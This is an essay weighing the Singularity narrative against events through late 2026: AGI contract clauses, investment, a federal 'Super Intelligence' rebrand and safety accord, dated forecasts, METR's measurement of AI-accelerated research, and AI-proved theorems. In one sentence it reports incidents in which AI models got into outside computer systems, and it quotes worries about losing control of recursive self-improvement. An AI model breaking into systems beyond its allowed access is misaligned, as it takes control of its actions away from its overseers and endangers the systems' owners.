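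In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) makes a criticism similar to Davis's but broader. Grba describes a "metaphysical" layer of speculation about AI that feeds fantasies of omnipotence and immortality and has merged with the industry's economic momentum. Grba also doubts that technology companies would give up their privileges for everyone's benefit, which is a fair objection to anyone who expects the Singularity to make the world equal. But Grba's charge that institutes worried about extinction help the industry spread its message misses part of their effect, since the same worries led Anthropic to hold back its first chatbot.

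### Who gains authority?

The story may also give some people more say over the future. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published by Noema magazine in December 2025, O'Sullivan describes technology "prophets" who say that a godlike machine is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, O'Sullivan argues that once people accept that AGI is inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built", and a small group of technologists ends up deciding for everyone.

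A person who warns of a danger usually gains a say in how to handle it, especially if nobody else understands the machine. O'Sullivan is right to be suspicious when the person giving the warning is also building the machine.

But O'Sullivan also writes that the forecast has "very little to do with any scientific consensus". There is no consensus, but many of the researchers in Katja Grace's survey found the argument for an intelligence explosion plausible. Some people who take the forecast seriously also don't work for AI companies. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. They were asking the question O'Sullivan says people stop asking.

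### A contract that mentions AGI

General AI became part of a contract in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology only up to the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, using the company's definition of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The clause was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the non-profit's control.

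In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test for AGI, which OpenAI would meet when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. Belsunces Gonçalves sees this as a sign that the case for AGI rests more on financial speculation than on proven abilities. But two companies that might end up in court need a test a judge can apply, and profit is easier to measure than intelligence. It is still a strange test, because a very profitable advertising system might pass it and a machine that proved great theorems but earned little could fail.

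In a podcast interview in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to announce its own success. He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent a year.

The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025, and the new version relied more on dates and less on the definition of AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

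Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms again in April 2026, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026). *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that the new terms let Microsoft compete with OpenAI directly. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that Microsoft had given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models. These reports describe bargaining between two companies, not a finding that AGI had arrived, and they leave unclear whether the panel still has a role.

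The history of the clause fits poorly with the theory of deep hype. A vague idea of AGI may have helped OpenAI raise money, but its biggest investor wanted a more exact definition once large sums depended on it.

### Three trillion dollars

By Bloomberg's count in late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and some of it is unrelated to AI. According to Fortune, all of these companies except Oracle planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026. Those four had spent about $410 billion in 2025.

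Some of this spending meets demand that already exists. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ*, reports that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. These were real sales, but OpenAI pays its suppliers partly with its investors' money. Amazon, for example, both invests in OpenAI and rents computers to it. A supplier's sales today can therefore depend on investors' hopes for the future.

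By late October the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. They must expect sales to grow a great deal.

That expectation doesn't require a Singularity. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, partly because of a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Many of the companies went bankrupt.

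Similar reasoning can explain OpenAI's share price. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. For an investor to earn 10 percent a year, OpenAI would have to be worth about $3.6 trillion after ten years, or 2.6 times as much. If its shares then sold for 25 times yearly profit, it would have to earn about $145 billion a year, compared with the roughly $100 billion Alphabet earned in 2024. That would make OpenAI one of the most profitable companies in history, which is very ambitious but doesn't require it to transform life beyond recognition.

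Fear of falling behind explains some of the rest. In 2024 Sundar Pichai told investors that the risk of spending too little on AI was dramatically greater than the risk of spending too much. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that being too slow would be riskier if superintelligence came soon. Here the story did affect how much spending seemed reasonable, because a small chance of missing superintelligence can justify a lot of wasted spending. But Zuckerberg was worried about losing a race and gave no sign of trying to escape death.

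Current customers and ordinary hopes of growth can therefore explain most of the spending. The story matters most for companies such as Safe Superintelligence and investors such as Son. It probably also makes other companies and investors willing to take bigger risks.

### "Super Intelligence" becomes official

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. The order requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Agencies also "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting, according to the text in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

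The order justifies the change by calling today's systems "a new era of Super Intelligence". As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already called artificial intelligence. That is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition would include a spam filter, which is far from superintelligence in Chalmers's sense.

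*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order does not change the wording of existing statutes, regulations and contracts, or which technologies federal law covers. The coverage could change later, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The draft was due on 28 November.

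The old name began to disappear within weeks. On 2 October the government's website AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and did not mention "Super Intelligence". Inside the Suits found that by the end of the month the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applied the new name to the past, crediting the previous administration with "SI policies". Other agencies have been less thorough. Giella found that half of the twelve projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence still had "AI" in their names.

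Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. If that is right, the order uses the story of the Singularity for political advantage, and there is no sign that officials adopted the term because they longed for the Singularity. Trump also seems to like the word, though. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said in December, adding that "sometimes it might be too super".

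The new name could make superintelligence in the older sense harder to regulate. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. If Congress used the order's definition, the ban would cover spam filters as well as machines that could outsmart every living person. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would keep the term for systems at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

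Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of safeguards. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should monitor them for dangerous abilities. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

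The accord is voluntary, though its text leaves open that some of these measures may eventually become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Reuters reports that the White House set a deadline in early December, and that the six companies agreed to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the month.

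The accord is good evidence for O'Sullivan, because when the government wanted rules for superintelligence, it asked the companies building it to sign a promise. But the accord was also a response to a run of incidents in which the companies' AI models had got into outside computer systems. Governments have also often let industries regulate themselves when no story about the end of history was involved.

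### What the story costs

A story that helps a company raise money can also frighten people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Giella quotes this in the same article as Sanders's call for a ban. Company leaders who tell the public that their products might escape human control should expect politicians to propose stopping those products.

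In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, which is a reason for some caution about the poll's wording. A Pew survey the same year found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but people also worry about jobs and human relationships, so the idea of the Singularity doesn't explain all of that concern.

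Investors seem less easily frightened. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning may be partly a boast, but it also has a legal purpose, since American companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks and investors can sue them for leaving one out.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

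American law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because customers then get less for their money. But several executives can publicly call for an industry to slow down without having agreed on anything. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors cannot support such a case without facts suggesting that they actually agreed, so the subscribers will need more than the executives' public statements.

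The suit could do harm even if it fails. A company that fears superintelligence but expects its rivals to continue would want an agreement with them, and the suit gives its lawyers a new reason to advise against one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

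## How have the predictions fared?

An agreement to slow down is worth a legal fight only if the Singularity might happen. For more than a century, people have predicted dates for it or something like it. Some of those dates have passed, and others are only a few years away.

### Seven dated forecasts

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Thought will reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921, or by about 2025 on a slower timetable. | Failed |
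| Good, 1965 | "It is more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive "during the next thirty years". | Failed |
| Vinge, in the same paper | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." | Open |
| Kurzweil, for 2029 | "An AI will pass a valid Turing test" and so reach the human level. | Open |
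| Kurzweil, 2005 | "I set the date for the Singularity" as 2045. | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". | Met |

Adams's later date fell in the middle of an AI boom, but neither outcome he had imagined happened. Good gave his prediction only slightly better than even odds, so its failure alone does not make it foolish. But it was not close, since computers in 2000 still could not hold a sensible conversation, even though one could beat the world chess champion.

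The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising such machines for thirty years, so Vinge added a second version of his forecast with fixed dates, to avoid a "relative-time ambiguity". It is fairer to judge him by those dates, the last of which is four years away.

Altman's forecast is the only success in the table, and it also looked the least far ahead.

Davis complains that futurists keep pushing their predictions back, and compares them to Harold Camping, an American evangelist who predicted the world would end in May 2011 and then moved the date to October. This fairly describes the first few decades of AI forecasting, when researchers repeatedly expected human-level machines within about twenty years. It doesn't fit Vinge, whose predicted window hasn't changed since 1993, or Kurzweil, who has kept to 2029 since 1999.

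### How good is Kurzweil's record?

Kurzweil often cites a success rate of 86 percent for his predictions. The figure comes from his own 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in which he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct (meaning that they came true within a year or two), 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. The 86 percent counts the first two groups, which make up 127 of the 147.

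Kurzweil marked his own predictions generously. For example, he counted his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery as correct because people carried computers in their pockets and wore small music players clipped to their clothes.

In an independent test, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the same chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements that Kurzweil had made about 2019, and the volunteers rated more than half of them simply false.

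The volunteers' verdict is more believable than Kurzweil's because they had no reputation at stake, but neither percentage is strong evidence for or against the Singularity. The score depends on how many separate predictions the scorer counts in a paragraph, and a correct guess about wireless headphones counts as much as one about machine intelligence. Kurzweil's formula for the price of computing power has been more accurate.

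In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under the rules of the bet, three judges each question every candidate for two hours. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, found that people mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes. Passing the longer test would win Kurzweil the bet, but it wouldn't show that the machine could do everything a person can.

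### Is AI speeding up AI research?

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, so evidence of whether it does matters more than how accurately anyone has predicted dates. The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

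The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks with clear answers, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

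The figure of two is uncertain. The main published measure combines scores on many standard tests into a single index. According to Lorica, the acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, so outsiders can't check it. In METR's favour, its staff had no shares to promote and, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had not expected a substantial acceleration.

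Mowshowitz thinks the results from unreleased models rule out a single jump in progress, because they show progress continuing at the faster rate. Anthropic's public models alone could fit this less dramatic explanation, in which progress jumped when Anthropic released the first Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. Such a jump need not lead to another.

### What a doubling would mean

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) gives the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

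AI models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to become twice as fast. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the labour, so doubling its speed would take four times the labour and tripling it would take nine times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up in their labour must now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

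That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for experienced programmers' tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly for this reason.

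AI had begun to speed programmers up in data newer than the 2025 experiment's, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). People who doubted that AI was useful for serious programming often cited that experiment, which tested models from early 2025.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

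In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less definite in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just under two but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

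Anthropic then told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, it said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore largely a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

This history counts against the idea that companies always exaggerate how close they are to superintelligence. In August, Anthropic chose the more modest of two defensible descriptions. But it had a reason to be modest, since crossing a danger threshold attracts regulators, so the episode doesn't show that its other statements are free of hype.

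### From faster research to an explosion

Faster research could bring general AI sooner without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the METR assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

For AI to keep speeding up its own development, more capable models must add a lot of useful research labour, that labour must produce more research even if computing power stays the same, and the research must produce still more capable models. Davidson finds the link from capable models to labour much stronger than expected, since a moderate improvement in the models greatly increased the work they could do. The evidence for the link from labour to research is weaker. A doubling of research speed rules out the view, which Davidson has seen some economists hold,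 that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large gain. But the shortage might still prevent the next doubling, or the one after that.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. An intelligence explosion would require each gain to produce a larger one, and nobody has yet measured whether this happens.

### Thirty-two famous problems

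Mathematics provides the clearest public evidence of what AI can now do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

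Ranking the problems by mentions is sensible because it kept AI companies from choosing problems that suited their models. AI also did more than search for counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

In October OpenAI released results on 372 problems, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000. About 63 percent of the results were full solutions, so the model completely solved roughly 6 percent of the problems it tried. That rate is still extraordinary for important open problems, particularly as each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

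In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of these results but considers that a poor test, because mathematical ideas usually take time to help other sciences. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that the results are useless. It also means that the theorems have not yet led to the new medicines or machines, and Kurzweil's forecasts depend on the machines.

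In computer security, too, discoveries can increase faster than their effects. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares databases of software weaknesses and finds that the number of known weaknesses has grown much faster than the number attackers have exploited.

### Which sceptical claims have events overtaken?

In 2021 Davis called general AI a "distant and speculative possibility" and "a possibility, not a probability". "Distant" now looks wrong, or at least much too confident. AI systems have proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, and many people who study the subject expect general AI within a few years. Present systems already meet some definitions of it.

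Davis also wrote that AI technologies were "still not capable of performing without human operation and/or intervention". That was reasonable for most systems in 2021. AI agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the claim is no longer true of ordinary tasks. AI development as a whole still requires human intervention. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, but people were still supervising it. Part of what Davis meant by general AI was a system that improves itself completely free of human intervention, and no AI system does this yet.

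The essay also accuses futurists of an "alchemy" error, the cyberneticist Igor Aleksander's term for believing in an eventual discovery where there is nothing to discover. The charge does not fit AI research, which has plainly made real discoveries, whatever general AI turns out to be.

Other sceptics made more specific forecasts. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, arguing that ever larger neural networks would not be enough and that AI needed to combine them with older methods based on symbols and rules. Deep learning did not stall when the title suggested it would. But today's systems write computer code and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools, so Marcus may have been partly right about what would help.

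Several of Davis's points still hold because they never depended on how fast AI improved. Davis says intelligence is not a stable, measurable quantity, and a record of solved problems doesn't refute that. Davis's warning that journalists and companies treat progress in one narrow area as progress towards general AI is also still useful. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might be poor at running a hospital, and finding out would require testing it in one.

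### When do forecasters expect it now?

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its dates repeatedly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The group considered that the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared measurable progress in 2025 with their group's scenario and found that it had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Like Kurzweil, they were judging their own predictions, but they reported that they had been too optimistic.

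At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the forecasts. Within a week of METR publishing its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed it down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

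They said they had changed their minds because they estimate that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. Every revision in 2026 moved the dates earlier, which suggests that the group had been underestimating progress throughout the year. It may now have corrected this, or it may have overreacted to one assessment. Most of its newest methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent checks.

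Others who have followed the same events expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He still saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In earlier work, Erdil argued that research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on clever researchers. Davidson thinks this bottleneck is still possible.

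In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they expect people and organisations to determine how fast AI changes the world, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

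METR's findings don't contradict this, because METR also measured mostly tasks with clear answers. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff, satisfy its regulator and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The argument would be weaker if a superintelligence could do the reorganising itself, or if a company could replace a whole hospital. Kapoor and his co-authors do not assume that faster research will lead to a superintelligence.

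### What about living for ever?

Progress toward Kurzweil's forecasts about bodies and brains has not accelerated in the same way. Davis quotes his prediction that in the 2020s or 2030s people would finish reverse-engineering the entire brain and that "nanobots will be operating our consciousness". No such nanobots exist. In 2024 scientists finished a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Even a complete wiring map of a human brain would not, on its own, show how to run a mind on a computer.

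A few people with paralysis can move a cursor using a brain implant, which helps them but is very far from merging with a machine. As for ageing, nobody has yet lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

Better AI might speed up all this research, as Kurzweil hopes. But experiments in biology are slow, and Anthropic's evidence is about work done mostly on computers. That evidence should encourage people who hope to live forever only if they assume that the acceleration will continue and then extend to biology.

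The sudden break that Vinge predicted has not happened either. He thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it while "just tweaking some parameters", and that the world could be unrecognisable a month or two later. So far AI companies have measured the acceleration and reported it to investors, though they have disagreed over whether the figure was 1.97 or 2. Its speed did surprise several professional forecasters. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A second assessment of Anthropic in late 2027 could show whether its pace has stayed at twice the old rate or kept rising.
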